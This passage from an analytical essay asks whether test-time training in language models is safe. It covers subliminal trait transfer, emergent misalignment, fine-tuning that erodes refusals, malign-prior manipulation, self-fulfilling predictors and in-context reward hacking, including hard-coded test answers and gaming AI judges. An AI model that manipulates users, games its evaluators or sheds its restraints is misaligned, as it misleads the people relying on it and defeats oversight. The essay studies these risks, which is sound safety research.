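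A supporter of Friston could say that the spider's model includes an expectation of mating, which makes staying at home surprising. That would again put a preference into the model and call it a prediction. Godfrey-Smith's second example is harder to explain this way. Many corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea, and fertilization depends on doing so at the same time as their neighbours. A coral never senses whether it timed this well, so good timing can't make its later sensations more predictable. You could say that the population registers the result, since genes for good timing spread, but Godfrey-Smith replies that "prediction" is then only a metaphor.

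These cases are good evidence that organisms can act effectively without reducing errors in their own predictions. They support a difference in kind between perceiving and acting, at least in purpose. But the problem for premise 2 remains, because the simulated agent of Buckley and colleagues does act on a prediction error, and an engineer can build such a system whether or not one ever evolved.

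### Where the error goes

The direction of fit therefore depends on which variables can change and how the error signal reaches them, not on the predictive loss alone. A fixed expectation is a goal only if its mismatch with the world drives something to reduce that mismatch. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal in this limited sense, because the mismatch turns on the heater. A broken thermometer that always reads 20 degrees doesn't, because the difference between its reading and the room's temperature has no effect on either.

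In TTT-E2E, the text is a constant in the gradient, so the error can only revise the fast weights. The frozen weights therefore don't turn the model's old expectations into goals. The update has the detective's direction of fit because it changes the model to match the text. In another system, the same cross-entropy loss could have the shopper's direction of fit, where the system acts on the world to make it match the model.

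Suppose a customer-service chatbot predicts that a customer will write "thank you", but the customer complains instead. A test-time-training update makes the model predict complaints from that customer with higher probability. Another system could keep its weights and its prediction of thanks fixed, pass the error through a model of the customer, and adjust its next message until thanks became likely. That message might be a helpful answer or a false promise of a refund.

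## What a limit on the number of steps bounds

Premise 3 of the defence is that a test-time-training update takes only a few small steps. This guarantees a limit, which you can calculate, on how far the weights can move. It is less clear how useful this limit is, since people care about what a model writes rather than the values of its weights.

### How far the weights can move

A gradient step moves the weights by the step size times the length of the gradient. Several steps can't take them further than the sum of those distances, just as ten one-metre steps can't take a walker more than ten metres from the start:

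distance from W₀ ≤ sum over all steps of η × (length of the gradient)

In the two-token example, W rose by 0.8 and then fell by 0.06. The bound after both steps is 0.86, and the actual distance is 0.74 because the steps partly cancelled out.

TTT-E2E takes 128 steps over a 128K context. With an illustrative step size of 0.01 and gradients no longer than 1, the weights would end up at most 1.28 from where they began. A move of that size, spread evenly over the 88 million fast weights, would change each by about 0.00014. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, the total distance would be only about 0.11. The KDA layers in Kimi K3 update on every token, so they would take about 128,000 steps over the same text. Premise 3 is true of them only if it drops "few" and relies on "small" alone.

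Limiting the number of steps does not by itself limit how far the weights can move, because the text determines how long each gradient is. Tandon and colleagues warn that gradients computed from a single token can easily explode by chance. The distance also depends on the optimizer. The widely used optimizer Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount, however small the gradient. With a step size of 0.0001 and 88 million weights, that step covers a distance of about 0.94. To guarantee a limit on the total distance, a developer has to cap the length of each step as well as the number of steps.

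### Why a few steps cannot search far

A gradient step uses only the slope at the current weights and doesn't compare alternatives, so 128 steps examine 128 settings of the weights, all near W₀. The slope reveals only improvements that begin with a small change. If a planning mechanism needed a hundred parts and none helped until all were in place, the gradient would contain no information about it. A short run of steps is therefore unlikely to build a planner in a model that doesn't have one.

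How much a limit on the number of steps restricts a search depends on what the steps vary. Agrawal and colleagues' robot planner often found a route through a maze in 100 gradient steps, fewer than TTT-E2E takes over a long document. It needed very little search because its steps varied a plan directly and its loss measured the distance to a goal. Premise 3 is reassuring about fast weights only because premise 2 already rules out that kind of loss.

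The best-known argument that pure prediction can become dangerous assumes vastly more search. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument about the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, an idealized method of prediction. It considers every program that would output the data seen so far and weights each n-bit program by 2⁻ⁿ. A program 10 bits shorter therefore counts about a thousand times as much, even if it takes a billion times as long to run.

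Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes how agents could manipulate the universal prior's predictions. Suppose you want to predict what someone will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning, and it may be shorter, because the early universe is easier to describe than a room with a person in it. A third simulates a different universe, where intelligent beings have built a simulation of ours. If those beings want to influence us, they could keep their simulation accurate for years and then change its output when an important decision depends on it. Some of the universal prior's predictions would then come from agents who chose them for their effects, even though the prior rewards only accuracy on past data.

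Xu guesses that specifying a universe with such beings might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes, judging from Conway's Game of Life, a very simple grid world that can produce complex patterns. Any program that accounts for the circumstances of an important decision would need perhaps a million bytes, so specifying the universe would add little to its length. Xu argues that the program needs no instruction to cheat, because the beings inside it would work out the strategy themselves. This is Xu's reply to the objection that a program that predicts well and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts well.

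The argument is still disputed. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist points out that no program can compute the universal prior, so the beings couldn't use it or simulate anyone who did, at least in the strict sense. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives the argument more credit than its author once did, because the universal prior doesn't account for the predictor itself running on a computer in the world, which might make this kind of attack possible. The author still has many reservations.

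Even if Christiano is right, the argument doesn't apply to a one-step update. It requires a search through all programs, with no limit on their running time. A gradient step makes a small change to the weights of one network instead of searching through programs. The network still runs through the same number of layers per token, far too few to simulate a universe. If the starting weights already contain something dangerous, the outer loop put it there over a very large number of steps, which a limit on the inner loop doesn't restrict.

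### A short move can have a large effect

The distance bound is about weights. To find out what a step does to an output, you also need that output's own gradient. For a small step,

change in output ≈ −η × (gradient of the loss) · (gradient of the output)

The dot product of the two gradients equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

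Suppose a chatbot complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and the log-odds of complying have a gradient of length 500. A step of length 0.01 along that gradient raises the log-odds by 5, so the chatbot complies 60% of the time. A step of the same length at right angles to the gradient has no effect, to first order. If the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient is 0.02, the log-odds rise by 0.1 and the probability only reaches 1.1%. But if all 128 steps over a long document have that same cosine, and the gradient stays about the same, the log-odds rise by 12.8 and the chatbot almost always complies.

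Training a network on one subject can affect its behavior on others, because the same parts of the network help to produce many different outputs. Gradients computed from real text therefore overlap far more than random directions do. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured this in a model with 14 billion parameters by comparing possible first steps of training with the direction that makes harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely. Steps computed from real text had cosines of around 0.02 with that direction. A random step had a cosine of about 0.000003, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles.

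### What one step can do from prepared weights

The effect of a step also depends on its starting weights. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, studied a method in which an outer loop prepares the starting weights for one or a few gradient steps, as in TTT-E2E. They proved that a sufficiently deep network has starting weights from which a single gradient step can approximate any learning algorithm, meaning any continuous rule that takes labelled examples and a new input and returns an answer.

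The proof constructs such weights. One step on one example can change each weight matrix only in a very simple way, but a stack of many layers can combine these simple changes into a complicated one. In the construction, the gradient writes a record of the examples into the middle layers. While the record is blank, the final layers only send information about the labels back through the gradient. Once the record contains something, they turn it into whatever answer the chosen algorithm would give. The learning rate only has to be non-zero, so making the step smaller doesn't prevent this in principle. The answer doesn't have to fit the examples, because the construction still works when the gradient points in the wrong direction.

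Finn and Levine prove that these weights exist, but not that training would find them, and they describe part of the construction as inefficient. The theorem also requires a loss whose gradient reveals the label. Squared error and cross-entropy qualify, but absolute error doesn't, because its gradient shows only whether a prediction was too high or too low. The step can't depend on the order of the examples within it.

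Their experiments suggest that training uses some of this capacity. They trained networks to infer a cubic polynomial from 40 points in one gradient step. Deeper networks did better, even though all the networks had about 40,000 parameters. Networks that received the coefficients directly gained nothing from more than one hidden layer, so the extra depth helped with learning from the points rather than with computing the polynomial.

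A few steps still can't search far. In the construction, the algorithm is already in the starting weights, and the step only supplies it with data. But a short update doesn't guarantee that the model's new behaviour is simple.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case in which training a model on one thing changed something seemingly unrelated. They told a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student often came to prefer the same animal.

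They also proved a theorem about a single small step. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher takes one step towards some trait. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, then to first order that step can't move the student away from the trait.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Its fondness for owls is a + 2b, its output on a number task is a − b, and both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. The teacher takes a step of size 0.1 that increases its fondness for owls, giving a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and a number output of −0.1. The student is trained only on that output. One step of size 0.1 on half the squared error gives it a = −0.01 and b = 0.01, which brings its number output closer to the teacher's and raises its fondness for owls from 0 to 0.01. The student's error comes from the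 part of the teacher's step that changed the number output, so reducing the error moves the student's weights in the same direction as that part.

If the number task were 2a − b, the teacher's move wouldn't change its output on that task, and the student would learn nothing. The result also depends on the student and teacher starting from the same values. A student that began with a = 0 and b = 0.3 would take a step that lowered its fondness for owls from 0.6 to 0.58.

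This is a problem for premise 3, because the theorem applies best to short updates. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as holding near the shared starting weights, with no guarantee that later steps stay aligned. But the theorem gives only the direction of the effect, and the effect of one step may be far too small to notice.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the alignment lasts. Their teacher was a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, with three extra, untrained outputs. The student learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. After about 300 steps, it could recognize 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. Its gradients had been almost at right angles to those for recognizing digits, with an average cosine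 of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each gradient that pointed toward recognizing digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to the layers that both sets of outputs share. It argues that noise works better than real images because noise stimulates all of those layers' features, including the ones that digits use.

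### The dispute over language models

The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that prompting the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a complex bias such as "AI is superior to humans". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the whole effect to LoRA, a popular method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on called an *adapter*. The adapter's *rank* limits how complicated a change it can make. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context, with one student naming wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

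*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the student mostly learns a single direction in the model's internal activity, close to the one the teacher's prompt induces. The gradients have a small but consistent component along that direction. Different models represent the same concept differently, which would explain why the trait rarely passes from one to another.

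*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) corrects part of this account. It points out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, although the lowest ranks need a much higher one. With the rate tuned for each rank, the most restricted adapters transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Penalizing large adapter weights strengthened transfer too. Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions favour simple changes, and that a preference for cats is a simple change.

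Keeping an update small in this sense therefore doesn't protect against hidden side effects, and can make them worse. The results for limiting the number of steps are somewhat better for the defender. When Feng and colleagues repeated the same 10,000 sequences, the preference for cats kept growing with each pass, so stopping early would have reduced it. Even their run on 25,800 sequences took nearly 800 steps. TTT-E2E takes far fewer steps over even its longest context, and trains whole MLP layers, so the 3% result is the closer comparison. The risk would be greater for a system that trained a small adapter on a lot of text written by copies of itself.

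### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In *emergent misalignment*, a related effect, training on visibly bad data changes a model's behaviour far beyond what the data cover. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

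Premise 3 depends on how soon this begins. Nadaf found a trace of it in the first step. A step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers about 7% more than a step on the same code with an educational framing. The size of this first effect on each group of questions had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with how far the model's preferences moved over the next 375 steps.

These results are easy to overstate. A first step on harmless chat leaned towards misaligned answers even more than a first step on insecure code did, so this lean doesn't by itself show that the data is bad. The first step mostly predicts how easily the answers to a question change at all. When the models answered freely after 375 steps, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. All of these results come from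 one model.

Other work suggests that visible changes can take tens of steps. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on examples produced misalignment in far fewer steps than reinforcement learning did. Training on secure code then reversed it within 35 steps on the main measure, though some other measures took much longer to recover. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such counts. It first found that a handful of good examples erased the misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths equalized, the models could be switched back and forth repeatedly.

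A gentler learning schedule may not help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules on one narrow task and found no strong case in which the model learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned.

The bad behaviour may appear this quickly because a few steps of fine-tuning only have to strengthen something that the outer loop had already put in the model. Nadaf found the directions in the model's internal activity, before fine-tuning, that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, although it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Adding them to the original model, without any further training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

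### Pursuing a goal and losing a restraint

So far, "dangerous" has covered two harms. A model could start to pursue some goal of its own, or it could lose a learned restraint, such as refusing to help with crimes. The second harm doesn't require the model to plan, search or have any interest in the outcome, because people can misuse a model that no longer refuses.

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily fine-tuning can weaken a model's restraint. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless chat summaries raised the share of malicious requests it complied with from 1.5% to 30.9%. Training on school mathematics raised it to 7.6%. In both cases, ten passes over a single example of a polite refusal then brought the share down to zero, without making the model noticeably worse at its new task.

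The repair is good news, but it also shows that about ten gradient steps are enough to change whether a model refuses. A limit that allows the repair also allows an equally large change in the opposite direction. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that adapting to a prompt alone at test time weakened refusals in several smaller models and barely affected the largest.

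Premise 3 is good evidence against the first harm if nothing in the starting weights already pursues goals, because building something that does would take a long search. It is weak evidence against the second, because the steps only have to overlap somewhat with the directions a restraint depends on to damage it. So premise 8, that the altered weights preserve the model's restraint, doesn't follow from premise 3, and a developer has to check it by testing refusals both before and after the updates.

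### Steps that accumulate

All these limits depend on the weights returning to W₀ after each session. With the illustrative figures above, the weights stay within 1.28 of W₀ if the system resets them. If it keeps them, the bound grows to 1,280 after 1,000 long sessions, or 128,000 steps. The actual distance might be much smaller, about 3.6 if the steps pointed in unrelated directions, but the effect of a consistent bias in the data would accumulate across sessions. After roughly 1.3 million sessions of 128K tokens, the 3-billion-parameter version of TTT-E2E would have taken gradient steps on as much text as it saw in its original training.

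Decay toward the starting weights, W₀, can stop the bound from growing. If the system removes 1% of the weights' distance from W₀ before each step, and each step moves them by at most 0.01, they can never get further than 1 from W₀, however many sessions there are. This keeps the model close to the one its developers tested, but the weights can still settle at the edge of that region, on the side where a hidden preference is strong or a refusal is weak.

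## What "no access to the environment" means

If a model keeps its updates from one session to the next, the direction in which it drifts depends on the text it trains on, so it matters where that text comes from. Premise 4, that the update has no access to the environment while it runs, seems to settle this. But the phrase runs together three claims:

- *Sealed computation*: the update can't affect the world while the computer is calculating it.
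- *Independent data*: the text the model trains on doesn't depend on what the model wrote earlier.
- *Unused output*: nobody acts on what the model writes.

A spam filter that retrains every night on the day's mail has no access to the environment while the retraining calculation runs. But spammers reword their messages to get past the filter, so its training data depend on its earlier behavior, and its output determines which messages people see throughout the day.

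### What a sealed computation rules out

A gradient step has no access to the environment, almost by definition. The computer multiplies and adds stored numbers, and it sends and receives nothing until it has finished. This offers limited reassurance, because a chess program's search for a winning move also runs without access to the environment.

One exception is that a network's calculations have physical effects on the chip that runs them. In an attack called *row hammer*, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A network's calculations could in principle do this by accident and change the number that records its loss.

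AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) why gradient descent wouldn't build on such an accident. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, differentiates the program as its developers intended it to run, so the gradients leave out the effects of memory faults. Trial and error runs the program with different weights and keeps whichever setting gets the lowest recorded loss, even if a memory fault lowered it.

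Suppose the intended loss is 1 + (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3, but any w above 5 causes a fault that sets the recorded loss to 0. If trial and error reached w = 5.1, it would stay there, because 0 is lower than the loss of 1 recorded at w = 3. Backpropagation at 5.1 gives the intended derivative, 4.2, so a step of size 0.1 moves w to 4.68 and the fault disappears. A fault might also corrupt the gradient calculation, but later steps wouldn't select versions of the fault that lower the recorded loss further. TTT-E2E uses backpropagation in its inner loop, so it has this protection.

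Byrnes builds a more general distinction on this. Every step of an algorithm has effects inside the algorithm and effects outside it, such as heat or a word on a screen. Processing is *within-universe* if no step happens because of its expected effects outside. Otherwise it is *4th-wall-breaking*, after the theatre term for actors who address the audience. Within-universe processing would run the same way and for the same reasons if the algorithm were encrypted in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. A robot that repeats a movement because it earned a reward in the real world breaks the fourth wall, but today's simulated robots don't, because their rewards arise inside the simulation.

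A gradient step on a document is clearly within-universe, but the network it modifies may not be. Byrnes suspected that training on existing data would not produce 4th-wall-breaking processing, because a network that started to do a little of it wouldn't predict any better. Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that training can produce behaviour it doesn't reward, if that behaviour comes with a simpler network. Byrnes replied that a network that can't plan in the real world should be simpler still. Hubinger doubted this, because the capabilities that good prediction requires, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies, might already enable a network to plan. Byrnes called his original claim a low-confidence hunch. The disagreement is mostly about the outer loop, since a few inner steps are unlikely to produce a planner.

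### Guessing what already exists

Most of what people call predictive learning is what Byrnes calls *postdiction*, a guess about something that has already happened but that the guesser hasn't seen. When GPT-3 learned to guess the next word of a text, someone had usually written that word years before. Similarly, someone who opens a parcel expecting a book and finds a screwdriver corrects a guess about what was already inside.

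Learning from true prediction is rarer than learning from postdiction, where the answer is fixed before the guess. Suppose you board a train at 8:00, expect it to arrive before its scheduled time of 9:00, and get there at 9:15. To learn from the prediction itself, you would have to return to your 8:00 state of mind and ask what you should have thought differently. The difference matters for safety because a forecast can help cause the event it predicts. In postdiction, training gives no reason to influence the answer because it is already fixed.

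Test-time training on a document is postdiction, which supports premise 2. But postdiction only means that the answer to the current guess is already fixed. It doesn't guarantee that later data will be independent of the model's outputs. In another of Byrnes's examples, a chatbot's messages can change what a customer writes next.

### The stock ticker

In this example, a postdictive learner watches a stock ticker along with other information relevant to the price. People are reading its internal expectations without its knowledge. When it keeps expecting a price to rise and the price doesn't, they conclude that the stock is cheap and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it keeps expecting a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against stocks. So its expectations of a fall are often wrong while its expectations of a rise seldom are, and it gradually stops expecting any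 price to fall.

As a simplified example, suppose a stock rises on half of all days and the learner correctly estimates the chance at 50%. After a few good days, its estimate drifts up to 52%. People start buying, which raises the true chance to 80%, so the estimate climbs towards 80% and later prices keep matching it. After a few bad days, the estimate might instead drift down to 48%. Nobody acts, so the true chance stays at 50% and the estimate returns there, from where it can drift up again. Sooner or later the estimate ends up near 80% and stays there.

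The learner never compares the effects of different expectations, and every update fits it to prices that already exist. The push towards optimism comes entirely from the people, who act on one kind of expectation and ignore the other. Byrnes couldn't think of a catastrophe from this that didn't sound far-fetched, but thought it was probably dangerous.

Byrnes suggests three ways to prevent the drift. You could leave the learner alone until it has finished learning, then freeze it and study what it has learned. You could read its predictions but never act on them in a way that affects its data. Or you could act on them and give the learner that information, so that it can learn that the price rose because people saw its prediction and bought the stock. With this third method, the learner may still learn the wrong explanation at first.

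### A document, a draft and a conversation

For a language model with test-time training, the computation is sealed in all three of these settings, but whether the other two claims in premise 4 are true depends on what the model is doing.

| Setting | Do earlier updates influence later training text? | Does anyone act on the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a fixed document | No | Not during the reading |
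| Continuing its own text | Yes, directly | Not until someone reads it |
| Talking with a person | Yes, through its messages and the person's replies | Yes, at every turn |

When a model reads a fixed document, the 100,000th token is the same whatever the first 99 updates did to the weights. The defence is strongest in this case and weaker if the model also chooses what it reads. For example, a research agent might read a web page, update its weights and then pick the next link. Each page is fixed, but the updates influence which pages the agent trains on.

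When a model continues its own text, it writes all the new training data. For Tandon and colleagues, training on such text is a by-product of writing long answers, but *With Greater Text Comes Greater Necessity* (2024) makes it the main method for writing long texts. The model writes a chunk, trains a temporary adapter on it and then writes the next chunk. The training input also includes the preceding text, to reduce the risk of overfitting. If a novel's first chapter happens to give the detective a limp, training on that chapter may make the limp more likely to return. As calculated earlier, though, such updates cause no drift on average if the model samples words with exactly the probabilities it computes. This loop could also run in the bunker, because it involves nobody outside.

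That changes once somebody selects the text. In the earlier calculation, the model wrote word A 60% of the time and B 40%. Suppose a user always accepts A but rejects B half the time and asks for another try. A then makes up 75% of the accepted words. If the model trains only on those, the average change in the log-odds of A goes from 0.6 × 0.4η − 0.4 × 0.6η = 0 to 0.75 × 0.4η − 0.25 × 0.6η = 0.15η. The model drifts towards what the user likes, although its loss is still the error in predicting existing text.

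Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove a general version of this. Next-token training on only the outputs that pass a filter changes the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest. They tested the effect on Qwen3 4B, using a plan-checking program to simulate users who share only the answers that work. After five rounds of writing plans, keeping the valid ones and training on them, the model solved almost three times as many block-stacking puzzles as before and five times as many Mars rover planning tasks. The training happened between deployments, so the result applies most directly to systems that keep their updates. Corrêa and colleagues warn that when users do the filtering, nobody has written down the reward, and it may conflict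 with the model's safety training.

In a conversation, the influence also passes through the user. If each exchange takes 500 tokens, TTT-E2E updates after every two exchanges, and the model uses the new weights to write its next message. Suppose early remarks lead the model to expect an anxious user. It asks more questions about what might be wrong, the user becomes more anxious, and the next update fits the model to the anxious replies. This could work like the stock ticker example, with the user in place of the buyers.

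One of Byrnes's remedies is partly built in, because the transcript includes the model's own messages. The model can learn that anxious replies from the user tend to follow its own worrying questions. But TTT-E2E's attention covers only the latest 8K tokens, or about 16 exchanges of this length, so a question may have left that window long before its effects appear. What the user does away from the keyboard may never appear in the text.

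### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about a company that builds a machine to answer any question about the future. The machine learns from its errors, and the people around it argue about whether it will end up manipulating the world through any of several mechanisms.

The most obvious possibility is that the machine chooses, from all the self-fulfilling predictions, the one that leaves the least error. To do this, it would have to compare the effects of different answers, and an ordinary predictive update leaves out the steering term that would reward this comparison.

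The machine can also end up making self-fulfilling prophecies without choosing to, and without the person using it intending that. In discussing the story, Demski imagined someone who often asks the machine what they will do next and then does it, if they can work out how. The machine learns the patterns that work best as suggestions, and the person's behaviour becomes more and more regular.

Suppose the machine announces either A or B, in proportion to how often it has seen each happen. When it announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens the other 1%. When it announces B, B always happens. If the machine starts by announcing A half the time, A happens in 49.5% of cases, so the machine lowers its estimate to 49.5%, and then to 49%. After 100 rounds it announces A 18% of the time, and after 500 rounds it almost always announces B, the more reliable announcement, as a deliberate search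 for the lowest error would have done. Demski noted that a machine that learned to anticipate this drift would switch to B sooner, so some of the optimization would then happen inside the machine.

The story also compares the machine to a prediction market, where people bet on future events. A trader who can cause an unlikely event can profit by betting on it first. Similarly, if parts of the machine gain influence by predicting well, one part might gain influence by using the machine's other answers to make its prediction come true. For this to happen, the learning process would have to reward a part for the effects of its earlier answers, which gradient descent on fixed data doesn't do.

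*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up to the debate about the story, adds that a machine could make self-fulfilling prophecies without a detailed model of itself, merely by believing in "superpredictors". For example, if it had learned that a certain box on a desk makes gloomy forecasts that come true, it might give a gloomy forecast for that reason, even if it had no evidence that it was the box.

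### An oracle that is scored only when nobody reads it

If the trouble comes from a system learning about a world that has already reacted to its answers, one solution is to have it learn only from cases where the world couldn't react. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a *counterfactual oracle* that works this way in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. (An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions.) They assume the worst case, in which the oracle has unlimited intelligence and would manipulate its readers into releasing it if this earned a reward.

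After the oracle answers, a random event called an *erasure* occurs with some small probability. If it does, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Its reward is therefore

reward = (1 if there is an erasure, otherwise 0) × (accuracy score)

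The oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads, so it can't raise its score by manipulating readers. With a proper scoring rule, it does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way, as an oracle that forecasts the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the oracle publishes a forecast, the company earns 70% of what it would have earned without one, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 gets a forecast of 6 and then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An ordinary predictor that kept refitting to published outcomes would settle on a forecast of 10.5, which would match the company's profit. The oracle's error fell to zero on erased forecasts, but every forecast it published was too low.

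This inaccuracy is sometimes welcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future dangers, we want forecasts that people then prevent from coming true. Other weaknesses are more serious. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if these happen once in 100 questions, it learns nothing from the other 99. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, so you can ask whether a medical treatment will work only if you are willing to test it even when you never see the forecast. After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, or the first might forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Byrnes also worries that an unread answer could leak through a side channel. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for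 planning. That would avoid throwing away real answers, but the forecasts would presumably be only as good as the imagined world.

The counterfactual oracle lets people act on its output while keeping its training data independent of that output. A chatbot could do something similar by taking gradient steps on documents the user uploads but not on the conversation, where nearly everything the user writes is a reply to the model. The chatbot would then retain less of the conversation once it had moved out of the attention window.

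### Optimization through feedback with frozen weights

So far, the influence has come back to the model through its weights, but it can also come back through the text in its context. In *reward hacking*, a system raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring without doing the task better. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes *in-context reward hacking* as the same problem without any change to the parameters. The model receives feedback on an attempt, tries again with that feedback in its context, and gradually departs from what its users wanted.

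An early demonstration was "Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" (2024), in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement among simulated readers. Engagement went up, and the tweets became more toxic. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) noted that toxicity was a side effect, so in "Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement" they tested whether the quality being optimized could itself get worse. GPT-3.5 edited college application essays for five rounds, using comments and scores from another instance of GPT-3.5. Human readers scored the same essays by the same criteria.

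The judge's scores ended up much higher than the human ones, which fell in the last round. Another instance of the judge, which saw each essay on its own, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange. The gap was also not statistically significant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. Pan and colleagues suggest that with a shared history, the author and judge came to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 showed the problem less.

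In 2024, *Honesty to Subterfuge* reported that GPT-4o, o1-preview and two smaller models could learn to game a task's specification purely by reflecting on their earlier attempts. Chen and colleagues tested more recent models on 184 programming problems. In each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two example tests, so that no correct program could pass every test. At each turn, a model saw one test that its program had failed and could revise the program. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four smaller models all solved fewer problems after the revisions than before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got steadily worse over the turns, although it kept improving when the tests were correct.

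Some of this may not count as hacking, because a failed test is also evidence about what the task is. A human programmer might reasonably conclude from one that they had misread the instructions. In most of the models, the most common fault was of this kind, with the program drifting towards a different problem. Blatant cheating, such as writing the wrong answer directly into the program, was rare in most of them. But training greatly changed the number of faults, which suggests that the models had learned to optimize for the feedback. Chen and colleagues counted 229 such faults in Qwen3 8B before reinforcement learning on programming and 855 after it. When they included wrong tests in the training, the count fell to 85, though the model then did slightly worse on a separate set of problems.

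Feedback can also have effects that outlast the session without changing the weights. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a system whose stored instructions changed in response to an AI judge's scores. One change introduced vocabulary the judge favoured, which raised the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Wahi concludes that a system can adapt to its evaluator even if its weights never change.

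These results are a partial defense of test-time training, because they show that freezing the weights wouldn't remove the problem. To find out what the updates add, researchers would have to run a frozen model and an updating one in the same feedback loop. The two might well differ, because a frozen model loses the feedback when someone clears its context. A TTT-E2E system that cleared the text but kept the fast weights would carry the effects of one user's reactions into its conversation with the next user.

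## Local losses and the training that shapes them

The outer loop shapes what the inner loop does, and the outer loop's score can cover a whole document or a whole game. This counts against premise 5, which holds that because the loss is local, nothing directs a step toward later benefits. A defender could use that premise to argue that any such carry-over is accidental, since no update depends on the next conversation.

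### Two senses of "local"

A loss is *local in time* if it counts only the error on the current token or batch. It is *local in the network* if each layer has its own error, which doesn't depend on how other layers use its output. The key-value layers of Sun and colleagues and the KDA layers in Kimi K3 use losses that are local in both senses. The loss in TTT-E2E is local only in time, because it measures the error at the end of the network, and the gradient travels back through the last quarter of the layers.

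A network performs worse when each layer has its own loss than when all layers share a single next-token loss. Tandon and colleagues compared these designs by converting one into the other step by step, using models with 760 million parameters. With sliding-window attention and no updates, the loss was 2.827. Updates with a separate key-value loss in each layer lowered it to 2.818, and replacing those losses with a single next-token loss lowered it to 2.806. They treat differences of 0.001 as noise, so the last improvement is real and gives designers a reason to abandon layer-specific losses.

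A loss that is local in the network prevents a layer's update from responding to errors in the model's final output, while a loss that is local in time prevents an update from worsening the current score to improve a later one. With either kind of locality, a forecast can still influence the event it is scored on, as the newspaper's flour forecast did.

### The outer loop sets the exercise

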